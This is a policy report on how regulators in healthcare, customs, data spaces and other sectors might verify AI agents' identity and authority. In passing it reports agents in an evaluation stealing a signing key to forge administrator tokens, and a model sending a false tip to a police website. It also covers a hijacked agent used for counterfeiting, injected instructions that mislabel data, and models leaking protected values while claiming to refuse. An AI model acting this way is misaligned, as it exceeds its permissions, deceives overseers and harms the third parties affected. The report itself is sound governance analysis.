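The manufacturer can attach its own credential to the reply, so each side can check the other. Regulators such as the FDA and state pharmacy boards can hold a separate credential, which helps a company tell a real official request from a fake one. The issuer takes no part in these exchanges, so it can't learn who is asking about whose products.

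### What the credential leaves open

The credential proves that the pharmacy exists and has a licence, but not whether a pharmacist, a conventional program or an AI agent made the request. The Partnership for DSCSA Governance uses "authorization" to mean checking the company's status, so a request can pass this check even if nobody at the pharmacy wanted to send it.

The pharmacy's signature is meant to show that it approved this use of its credential. In practice, the pharmacy may have approved only the verification service, which can then get a signature for every request it handles. If an attacker hijacked the pharmacy's agent and used it to test thousands of serial numbers for a counterfeiter, each request would include valid proof of the pharmacy's licence.

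The pharmacy should stop the agent by cutting off its access to the verification service rather than by having the credential revoked. The issuer revokes the credential when the company's status changes, not when its software misbehaves, and revocation would also stop the pharmacists from using it. The pharmacy's wallet records every credential it has presented, but the pharmacy would also need its own log to trace a request to the agent.

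Company-level proof is probably enough for a yes-or-no answer about one pack, because a wrong request does little harm. It offers less protection for trace requests, which are used to find out who has owned a product and could reveal a company's customers. The Open Credentialing Initiative, which writes the technical specifications, encourages wallet makers to allow for other company credentials. The pharmacy could use one to name its agent and limit the agent to verification requests, but manufacturers' software would have to recognise and check the credential.

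The blueprint lets companies use manual checks instead of digital credentials, such as looking up a licence in a state's public records. NABP's *An Interoperable Pathway to DSCSA Authentication and Credentialing* reports a survey, shared with the industry in 2022, in which only three of 41 companies planned to require a digital credential from another trading partner, and ten preferred email or another secure channel for verification requests. NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, promotes its own directory as an alternative. The survey is small and old, but it suggests that many companies would have to recognise agents through channels where a convincing message is easy to write.

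### Can an agent file with customs?

Before the medicine can go on sale, someone has to declare it to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). An importer can declare its own goods without a licence, but the federal rules in eCFR's *Customs Brokers* require anyone who declares goods for others to hold a customs broker's licence. An AI agent can't qualify for one, either as an individual or as a corporation. An individual broker must be a US citizen aged at least 21, have good moral character and score 75% or more on an exam. A corporation can hold a licence if at least one of its officers is a broker.

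A customs broker's unlicensed clerks can work under its licence. The broker either gives a clerk a power of attorney to sign documents or notifies CBP that the clerk may act for it. But the rules define an employee as a person who meets the common-law definition, which excludes software. It makes more sense to treat an AI agent as the broker's tool, like the filing programs that brokers already use. The agent could then prepare and submit a declaration, and the broker would be responsible for it.

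The broker must also exercise "responsible supervision and control". Several of the factors that CBP considers would work for an agent, such as how often CBP rejects the broker's filings and how often a licensed broker audits them. The rule on employing enough licensed brokers is harder to apply. It takes into account subordinates' skills and physical proximity, but these are little help in deciding how many brokers should supervise an agent that prepares thousands of filings a day.

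CBP's records of who does the work would be incomplete too. A broker must report the name, social security number, date of birth and home address of every employee, and update the list within 30 days of a change. The list covers only employees, so CBP could have no record of an agent that prepares most of a broker's declarations.

The importer authorises the broker through a power of attorney. If a freight forwarder is paid for referring the importer, the broker must get this document directly from the importer. This avoids the uncertainty of delegation through intermediaries between the importer and the broker, but the broker still has to record what it has allowed its AI agent to do.

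### Who runs the filing agent

An agent that is lawful in a broker's office may be unlawful when an unlicensed technology company offers it as a service. The federal definition of "customs business" includes preparing documents for CBP, even if somebody else signs and files them. It excludes only some compliance work between related companies and the "mere electronic transmission" of data received for that purpose.

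CBP applied this definition to an unlicensed foreign company in January 2026. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, reports that the company had conducted customs business by filing importers' registration forms and operating a tool that read their shipping documents. The tool could copy what it read into a customs declaration, and CBP has consistently held that an unlicensed company may not enter data into a filing, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*. The company's use of its AI classification system could also count as customs business if it influenced filings.

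Business Law Today's *Customs Business Confusion* explains that CBP had reached a similar conclusion about people in December 2023, when it ruled that using workers abroad to type shipping data into a filing system was unlicensed customs business. The legal result therefore seems to depend more on who is responsible for preparing the filing than on whether a person or a program does it.

A licensed broker that rents an agent from a vendor is in a less certain position. eCFR forbids a broker to let anyone unlicensed use its licence, except its own authorised employees. The arrangement would be safer if the vendor supplied only the software and the broker controlled and checked the filings. The broker may also need each client's written permission before the vendor's model can read its invoices, because client records are confidential. Brokers must also conduct customs business within US customs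 territory, but the rule does not specify where an agent is working if its model runs on a server in Dublin.

### Claims about automated trade compliance

In Glover's second case for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, importers' and exporters' agents take data from company systems, assemble customs filings and submit them without human intervention. The customs authority's agents check the filings against tariffs, licensing requirements and signs of risk. Each company's agent carries proof of its authority, which might cover only certain goods, countries or dates. In the United States, an importer could probably run such an agent for its own goods, but a vendor running one for several importers would need to consider CBP's ruling.

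Glover claims that pilots linked to government innovation programmes have greatly reduced importers' administrative costs and made document retrieval nearly instant. Glover doesn't name the pilots or give figures for the savings, so readers can't check these claims or tell whether an AI agent filed anything. The only compliance trial Glover gives a date for, September 2025, was about fraud. A global payments network and several banks reportedly made fraud detection twice as effective by training a shared model, but they tested it on synthetic transactions. None of this shows that a customs authority has accepted an agent's identity.

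### Agents in industrial data spaces

Customs filings depend on facts from other companies, such as where an ingredient came from. A data space lets companies exchange such facts under machine-readable contracts while each keeps its own data. Each company runs software called a connector, which negotiates the contracts and decides whether a transfer may go ahead. Identity usually belongs to the company here too, as in Catena-X's *CX-0149 Dataspace Identity and Identification*, a standard for the car industry's data space.

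The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) added a chapter on agents, *AI and Dataspaces*, to its rulebook in 2026. The chapter contains descriptions and recommendations, not binding rules, although IDSA says it sets "initial requirements". Companies agree on a contract, and their agents receive tokens to carry it out. In one design, the data buyer's software "guarantees that policies of the data sharing contract will be respected", but the chapter doesn't explain how.

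IDSA has since proposed a credential that would give the recipient much more information about the agent. According to Turkmayali (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments*, it would identify:

- the legally responsible company
- the running copy of the agent
- the model
- the tools it may use
- its purpose
- its assurance level, based on tests or accreditation.

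An agent that passed work to another would also pass on these limits, but the industry hasn't agreed on how to declare such delegation or govern it at scale. Turkmayali also describes a pilot by NEC and EverySense Japan, in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated terms for sharing data. The agents took about 80 seconds and reached agreement about 95% of the time. The agreement rate doesn't show that the terms were good or that either agent had authority to accept them, and only the companies could conclude a binding contract.

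### Who approves an agent's translation

Companies often store the same facts under different names, and IDSA recommends using AI to translate between the names. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) points out that IDSA's rulebook doesn't specify who must approve the translation, even though it can determine what other companies' agents are allowed to see.

Suppose the Irish manufacturer's agent maps an old database of certificates of origin to the data space's shared vocabulary. It labels each field as public, commercial or identifying, and the contract hides the identifying ones. If the agent labels the buyer's name as public, outsiders can read it even though the contract hasn't changed. A malicious instruction in the old database could cause this, or the agent could make a mistake.

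Lee and Lee, of the Korea Trade Network, would let an agent draft translations and policies but never publish them. A human would approve the exact draft, and any change to a field's label would need two approvers. They tested the idea by making 90 changes to a model contract and checking each against 344,512 possible requests. Six of the changes only relabelled a field, and all six altered what agents could see. A checker that read only the contract's text missed them, while one that also examined the labels sent them all for review.

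When the checker read its other rules literally, it missed 33 of the 69 changes to the contract's text that had a real effect. With a broader reading, it caught all 69 but also flagged all 15 harmless changes. The experiment measured only whether a change reached a reviewer, and a tired reviewer might still approve it. In simulations, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 companies, depending mostly on how often the companies submitted drafts. Lee and Lee haven't yet built the shared registry of labels that their design requires.

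### Keeping protected data from the agent

A second control worked well on tidy data. Lee and Lee turned a contract's privacy rule into a filter between the database and the model. The protected values reached the model in all 105 test cases when the system only instructed it to protect the data, and in none when the filter was used. Tests with nine configurations of live models gave the same result.

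The filter failed in all seven scorable cases where the protected value was outside its own field, such as in a free-text remark. Real trade documents contain many remarks and scans, so the filter's perfect score on values in their own fields is weak evidence of how it would perform on a typical shipment. Telling the model to keep the value secret isn't a reliable fallback. In a separate test without the filter, models revealed protected values in 52 of 895 adversarial trials, and in 27 of those 52 they quoted the value while refusing to disclose it.

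The tests also exposed a weakness in revocation. When the software checked the connector's revocation register before every action, it refused the agent 34 milliseconds after the company withdrew the contract. When it read only the contract, which doesn't show whether it has been withdrawn, it allowed all 439 actions the agent attempted over the next 30 seconds. A company joining a data space should therefore ask whether its partners' software checks the revocation register or only the contract.

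### Evidence about the agent's software

A recipient might also want evidence about the software inside another company's agent. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for documenting how a developer built a program and from what source code. Sigstore provides tools for signing software and recording the signatures in a public log. If the pharmacy's agent came with such evidence, the pharmacy could confirm that the vendor had built its copy and that nobody had altered it since. The evidence would cover the agent's components, but not how it behaves or what it is authorised to do.

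Signatures can also be forged by anyone who steals the signing key. Lee and Lee cite an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation stole a signing key from a server that supplied software packages and used it to forge administrator tokens. Someone who stole a developer's signing key could similarly make altered software look genuine. Sigstore reduces this risk by letting developers sign with keys they use once and discard, and developers can check its public log for signatures they didn't make.

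## What would sector regulators need before accepting an agent's identity?

A regulator could know exactly who built the pharmacy's agent and still not know who is accountable for it or whether anyone approved its latest update. Regulators settled these questions for people long ago. A medical board, for example, checks a doctor's degree and exam results before licensing her, publishes her licence status and can suspend the licence.

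Regulators in the five sectors haven't published a common list of what an agent's identity would need. The seven conditions in this table are an inference from what authorities already accept for people and companies. Each comes with a test that an agent could fail:

| Condition | What authorities accept now | Test for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable legal party | A lawyer's or customs broker's licence | The credential leads to a person or company that has agreed to answer for the agent and holds any licence the task requires |
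| Stated assurance level | Graded checks of a person's identity | The recipient can see how strongly the issuer checked the agent and its owner |
| Supervised issuer | Court clerks, licensing boards and audited certificate providers | A public authority can inspect the issuer and strike it off |
| Inspectable record | Claims files and signed prescriptions | Given one action from two years ago, the operator can identify the agent, its version, its principal and its permissions |
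| Tested revocation | Suspension of a licence or login | In a drill, every relying party refuses the agent within a stated time |
| Re-approval after change | Advance notice to a supervisor when a certificate service changes | A new model, tool or owner suspends the approval until someone renews it |
| Recognition by other authorities | Electronic signatures that are valid across the EU | A second regulator accepts the credential without repeating every check |

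Parts of the industry already ask for some of this. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, wants every working agent's chain of delegation to lead back to a responsible legal person. Two industry coalitions told NIST that auditors should be able to review an agent's identity, its delegation and the context of each transaction (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). They also want logs to separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

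The five sectors are unevenly prepared. In the next table, "yes" means that a careful organisation could pass the test today with existing tools and rules, mostly American ones:

| Condition | Healthcare | Insurance | Legal services | Cloud operations | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable party | Yes for reading records, unsettled for prescribing | Yes, the licence holder | Yes, the lawyer who signs | Yes, the company that runs the system | Yes, the company or its broker |
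| Assurance level | No | No | No | No | No |
| Supervised issuer | Partly, through network contracts | No | Partly, since courts issue logins only to people | Partly, since auditors check the platform | Partly, since the drug industry approves issuers for companies |
| Inspectable record | Partly, since the agent's name can get lost between organisations | Partly, for the insurer's own agents | Partly, in the firm's log but not the court's | Yes, if the company logs every layer | Partly, since most records stop at the company |
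| Tested revocation | Partly, inside one organisation | Partly, for the insurer's own agents | No, since disabling the login also stops the lawyer | Yes, inside the company's own account | Partly, and revoking a company's credential stops its staff too |
| Re-approval | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, since a vendor may change the model unannounced | No |
| Recognition | Partly, for organisations | No, states license separately | No, courts admit lawyers separately | Partly, through audits that several customers accept | Partly, for companies |

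Every sector can find someone to hold responsible. England's legal regulator did this by authorising Garfield.Law as a firm without licensing its software. But no sector, including healthcare under the Utah pilots, has a graded statement of how well an agent has been checked.

Recognition of agents' identities is weak even within one government. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A hospital run by one federal department therefore has little reason to expect another department to accept its agent without further checks.

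### How NIST grades a person's identity

NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, show what an assurance level can look like. The 2025 edition grades three things separately:

| What NIST grades | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofing: is this a real person, and the one they claim to be? | Basic details checked against a credible source | More evidence and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant | An on-site session with a trained member of staff, who also collects a biometric |
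| Authentication: is the same person back again? | One factor, such as a password | Two factors, with an option that resists phishing | A phishing-resistant login with a private key that can't leave its device |
| Federation: can another organisation rely on the login? | A signed statement from the identity provider | A statement meant for one recipient, under an agreement made in advance | The person also proves control of a key or device directly to the recipient |

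An agency chooses a level on each scale based on the harm that a mistake could cause. The scales are separate because a service may need a high level on one and a low level on another. An anonymous counselling service, for example, might want a strong login so that nobody else can read a user's messages, but not need to know who the user is.

The guidelines grade people and don't cover one machine logging in to another. Booth and colleagues nevertheless list them among the documents that NIST will apply, where relevant, to its project on agents. The login scale carries over fairly easily, since software can hold a private key. Proofing doesn't, because an agent has no passport or face to compare with a photograph. An agent version would have to grade something else in its place, and would probably need four scales:

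| What to grade | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to an owner | The operator's own statement | The issuer has checked the company, and a named owner has accepted the role | The issuer also monitors the owner's licence |
| Control of the key | A shared key or bearer token | A short-lived credential with proof of possession | A key in hardware that the operator can't copy |
| Configuration | A self-published description | A report of the model, prompt and tools, signed by the host | Hardware evidence from the agent's machine and the model vendor's servers |
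| Authority | The last issuer's word | A chain of delegation that the recipient can check | The principal's approval of this exact action |

Northside's booking agent might score well on its key and badly on its authority, and a single overall grade would hide this. Grading them separately would let a regulator set different minimums for different tasks. Reading appointment times might need only a moderate score for the key and a known owner. Accepting a settlement for a neck injury should need the driver's approval of the exact amount, however good the agent's hardware is.

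Agent levels would also go out of date faster than human ones, because a person's identity lasts, while a prompt edit can invalidate a configuration check made the day before. The credential would therefore have to state which version the issuer checked, and when. None of the four scales measures whether the agent does its job well, and even a hijacked agent can keep its valid credentials. Regulators would have to test performance separately, just as drivers must pass a driving test as well as prove their identity.

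### How the EU supervises issuers

An assurance level is worth little if any company can award it to its own agents. The EU faced the same problem with electronic signatures, and its eIDAS regulation solves it by supervising the companies that issue the certificates. A company that wants to become a "qualified" trust service provider goes through several steps:

1. An accredited assessor audits the service.
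2. The company sends the assessor's report to the national supervisor, which decides whether to grant qualified status.
3. The country adds the service to its trusted list, a signed public file that software can read. Only then may the company sell the service as qualified.
4. An assessor repeats the audit at least every two years, and the supervisor can order one at any time.
5. If the company breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, the supervisor can withdraw its status, and the list shows the change.

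The European Commission publishes a master list that points to the national lists. A Portuguese court's software can therefore check an Estonian certificate without a contract between the court and the issuer. American insurance and court logins lack this kind of recognition.

Two other rules for qualified providers come close to what agents need. A provider must tell its supervisor at least a month before changing its service and at least three months before closing. Unusually, if a customer suffers a loss because the provider broke the regulation, the law also presumes the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

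A company can already let an agent use its qualified seal, the corporate counterpart of a signature. The recipient then knows which company sealed the document and that a supervised issuer checked that company, but not which agent applied the seal or who told the agent to apply it.

An agent version should probably list issuers and leave out individual agents, since a hospital group might start and stop thousands of copies a day. The two-yearly audit would have to measure things that certificate audits don't cover now. The assessor could draw a sample of agents and check these results:

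- the share whose named owner confirms responsibility for them
- the share whose running model, prompt and tools match the issuer's record
- the time between an order to revoke and the last request that any relying party accepted
- the share of changes that led to a new approval before the agent went back to work.

The third figure should come from a drill in which the assessor blocks one route. In the gateway experiment by Liu and colleagues, a receiver confirmed a revocation that never reached half the gateways, and an audit of the paperwork would have missed the failure.

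China's rules on generative AI create an official identity record for each registered service available to the public, according to Otsuka and colleagues. This record helps a citizen find the company behind a chatbot, but it is less useful to an insurer that wants to know which customer's copy sent a claim and on whose authority.

Supervision can also fail. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate provider, had passed its audits before an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates in 2011. EU rules are now stricter, but a regulator that relies on a listed issuer still needs to know how quickly everyone would stop trusting that issuer after a similar breach.

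### What Singapore and the AI Act ask for

Otsuka and colleagues describe two guidance documents that Singapore has written specifically for agents. The Cyber Security Agency's addendum of October 2025 treats identity spoofing as a distinct threat. It calls for a registry of trusted agents and for verifiable credentials backed by short-lived tokens, and it bars one agent from passing its privileges to another without explicit authorisation. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's governance framework of January 2026 sets out general principles, including accountability and human oversight.

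Northside could use the addendum almost as a checklist for its own agents. It would be less useful to an outside regulator, because each organisation keeps its own registry, with no supervised issuer backing it. A companion discussion paper acknowledges that agent identity and delegation remain unsolved and calls for standard protocols.

The EU's AI Act regulates record-keeping more than the identity of AI systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

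Six months is short for this purpose. If Northside's insurer used a high-risk agent in March and deleted its log in October, it could comply with the Act and still fail an inspection two years later.

The Act also specifies little about what a log must contain. It lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, whose logs must name the people who verified each result. A log for any other high-risk system could therefore meet the general duty without naming the agent's principal. Most claims agents fall outside the high-risk category.

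Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as pricing health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with AI is due to start in August 2026, but an agent can meet it without revealing whose agent it is.

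### NIST's project leaves out strangers' agents

The United States has no federal law on agent identity, so NIST's voluntary work matters more than it otherwise would. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, open for comment until 2 April, Booth and colleagues propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They would study how systems can tell agents from people, grant agents permissions, link them to users and log what they do. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would help a clinic judge a request that originated in a letter from an unknown sender.

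The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, data and policies as one graph and has delegation built in. NIST intends to produce a practice guide based on working examples that its laboratory builds with commercial products. The guide could give auditors a common reference, though companies wouldn't have to follow it.

The three suggested use cases are office work, security operations and software development, all inside an organisation. Booth and colleagues state that the first phase won't address "external agents from untrusted sources", though later phases might cover public-facing agents and agents that belong to individuals.

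Starting there is sensible because an organisation can observe and control its own agents, but it postpones the cases where regulators most need help. The driver's claims assistant is an external agent that an insurer has no reason to trust. Northside's agent is also external to the imaging centre, although a contract between them might make it trusted.

NIST has since begun a series of blog posts. In the first, published in August, it said the next would cover principles for durable design. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. The tenets aren't binding, but a sector regulator could turn them into conditions for accepting an agent's identity more quickly than it could write its own.

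### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

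The police could probably have traced very little by themselves. A web server normally records the time of a message, the sender's network address and some details of the browser. The address might have led to a cloud company and then, with a court order, to one of its customers. An ordinary form wouldn't have shown which model wrote the tip, what instructions it had or who had started it, and an investigator might not even have suspected that software was involved.

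If a gateway had signed all the model's requests with an agent credential, and a supervised issuer had vouched for the operator, the police could have checked the signature, found the issuer on a public list and phoned the operator the same day. The operator could then have used its log to find the version, the task and the responsible employee.

This works only if the agent can't get around the gateway. A model with an ordinary browser can fill in the form as a person would, and the police can't reject every unsigned tip, because frightened witnesses send those too. The scheme would also need widely used identity systems, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that the ones agents rely on are still maturing.

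Anthropic was therefore always going to have the best evidence, and it eventually connected the tip to one of its models. Detection failed first, and a better credential wouldn't have fixed that or stopped the model from sending the tip. Anthropic responded with containment, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A receiving party needs the operator to look for such incidents and report them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents monitor for unexpected activity, keep evidence, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. These practices are voluntary, so a regulator that wanted to rely on them would have to make reporting a condition of accepting the agent, with a deadline much shorter than two months.

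### Extend the existing rules or replace them?

NIST expects established identity standards to be the foundation for agents, and it has a good case for agents used inside a single organisation. Otsuka and colleagues, who disagree with NIST overall, report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. NIST concedes that consumers' agents are harder. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is exploring ways to give agents their own authenticators tied to a user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

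Otsuka and colleagues want a design that starts from first principles, and argue that an agent has no stable body or behaviour to anchor an identity and that more engineering alone won't close the gaps. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise calls traditional systems "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of interacting agents. Hushmesh told NIST that the weaknesses agents inherit from their operators add up when agents from different companies work together.

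No credential can prove what an agent intends. This is the most basic objection to accepting an agent's identity, but regulators have never required such proof from people. A customs broker's licence, for example, doesn't show that a particular declaration is honest. Customs authorities manage that risk with records, audits and the threat of revoking the licence, and they could use the same methods for the company behind an agent.

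The complaint about delegation is stronger. An insurer can't verify the third link in a delegation chain that began at Northside, however careful its own records are. Even here, replacing the existing frameworks completely seems unnecessary. The IETF drafts that would fix the problem extend OAuth, and the zero-trust framework ties an agent's identity to its model with decentralised identifiers, which are already a web standard.

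A third view is that technology-neutral rules are enough if organisations apply them properly. Maiti maps each type of threat to an existing part of HIPAA. For example, stolen keys come under access control, and differences that develop between machines come under the duty to re-evaluate security. That duty applies when operations change, so a hospital could require re-approval for a new model without waiting for a new law.

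Applying existing rules to agents works best for accountability. Federal courts didn't need a rule about agents to hold a lawyer responsible for what an agent files. It works less well where two organisations have to interpret the rules the same way. One hospital may decide that an agent is a "user" with its own identifier while another treats it as a doctor's tool, and both can defend their reading. Maiti also found no published guidance on agents in healthcare, and at the company in the study, supposedly similar machines were running software several versions apart.

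Most of the seven conditions depend more on regulators' decisions than on new technology. Next year, an insurance department could use existing standards to require a named owner, a revocation drill and the model version in every log entry. Checking a delegation between companies will have to wait for a format that both companies' software can process.

### Cost, surveillance and dependence

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) warns that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. A hospital group can spread the cost of an audit over thousands of agents, while a garage with three mechanics may have only one agent.

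Strict rules can also make agents harder to monitor. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when a company blocks agents without approved credentials, employees with legitimate work to do move them to channels that nobody logs. They cite a survey in which organisations expressed 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of them. The sensible response is to match identity requirements to the potential harm, as NIST's levels do. An agent that sends estimates for a garage could use a free credential from the garage's software vendor, and only an agent that moves money or opens medical records would need a credential from an audited issuer.

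The surveillance objection is harder to answer. An inspector wants to link an agent's actions over time, but a patient wants nobody to be able to do that. Zero-knowledge proofs let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without showing what is in it, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that someone can still see when the agent sought verification and from whom. By an estimate they cite, large companies already have about 144 machine identities for every human one, so records of these requests could describe an organisation's work in detail.

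One respondent to NIST proposed licensing agents as states license cars. Passers-by learn little from a number plate, but police can trace it to the car's owner. As a similar compromise, an agent could show a different identifier to each clinic or pharmacy, and only the issuer could connect them, when the law required it. The patient would then have to trust the issuer, because it would hold a list linking those identifiers, which separate identifiers were meant to prevent. Supervisors would need to inspect how issuers use that list as carefully as they inspect how issuers check agents' owners.

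Many companies already depend on a few large providers, since Microsoft or Amazon hosts their agents' identities. If regulators accepted only credentials from such platforms, a clinic that fell out with its provider could lose its agents' legal standing along with its software. Decentralised identifiers don't automatically prevent this, because somebody still has to run the registries and revocation lists. The EU's model offers some protection, because any company that passes the audit can join the list, and recipients must treat its qualified certificates like those of any other listed company. Regulators could also add a right to move an agent's records to another issuer, as the proposed European Business Wallet would. But if the audit is so expensive that only the largest providers apply, companies will still depend on those few.
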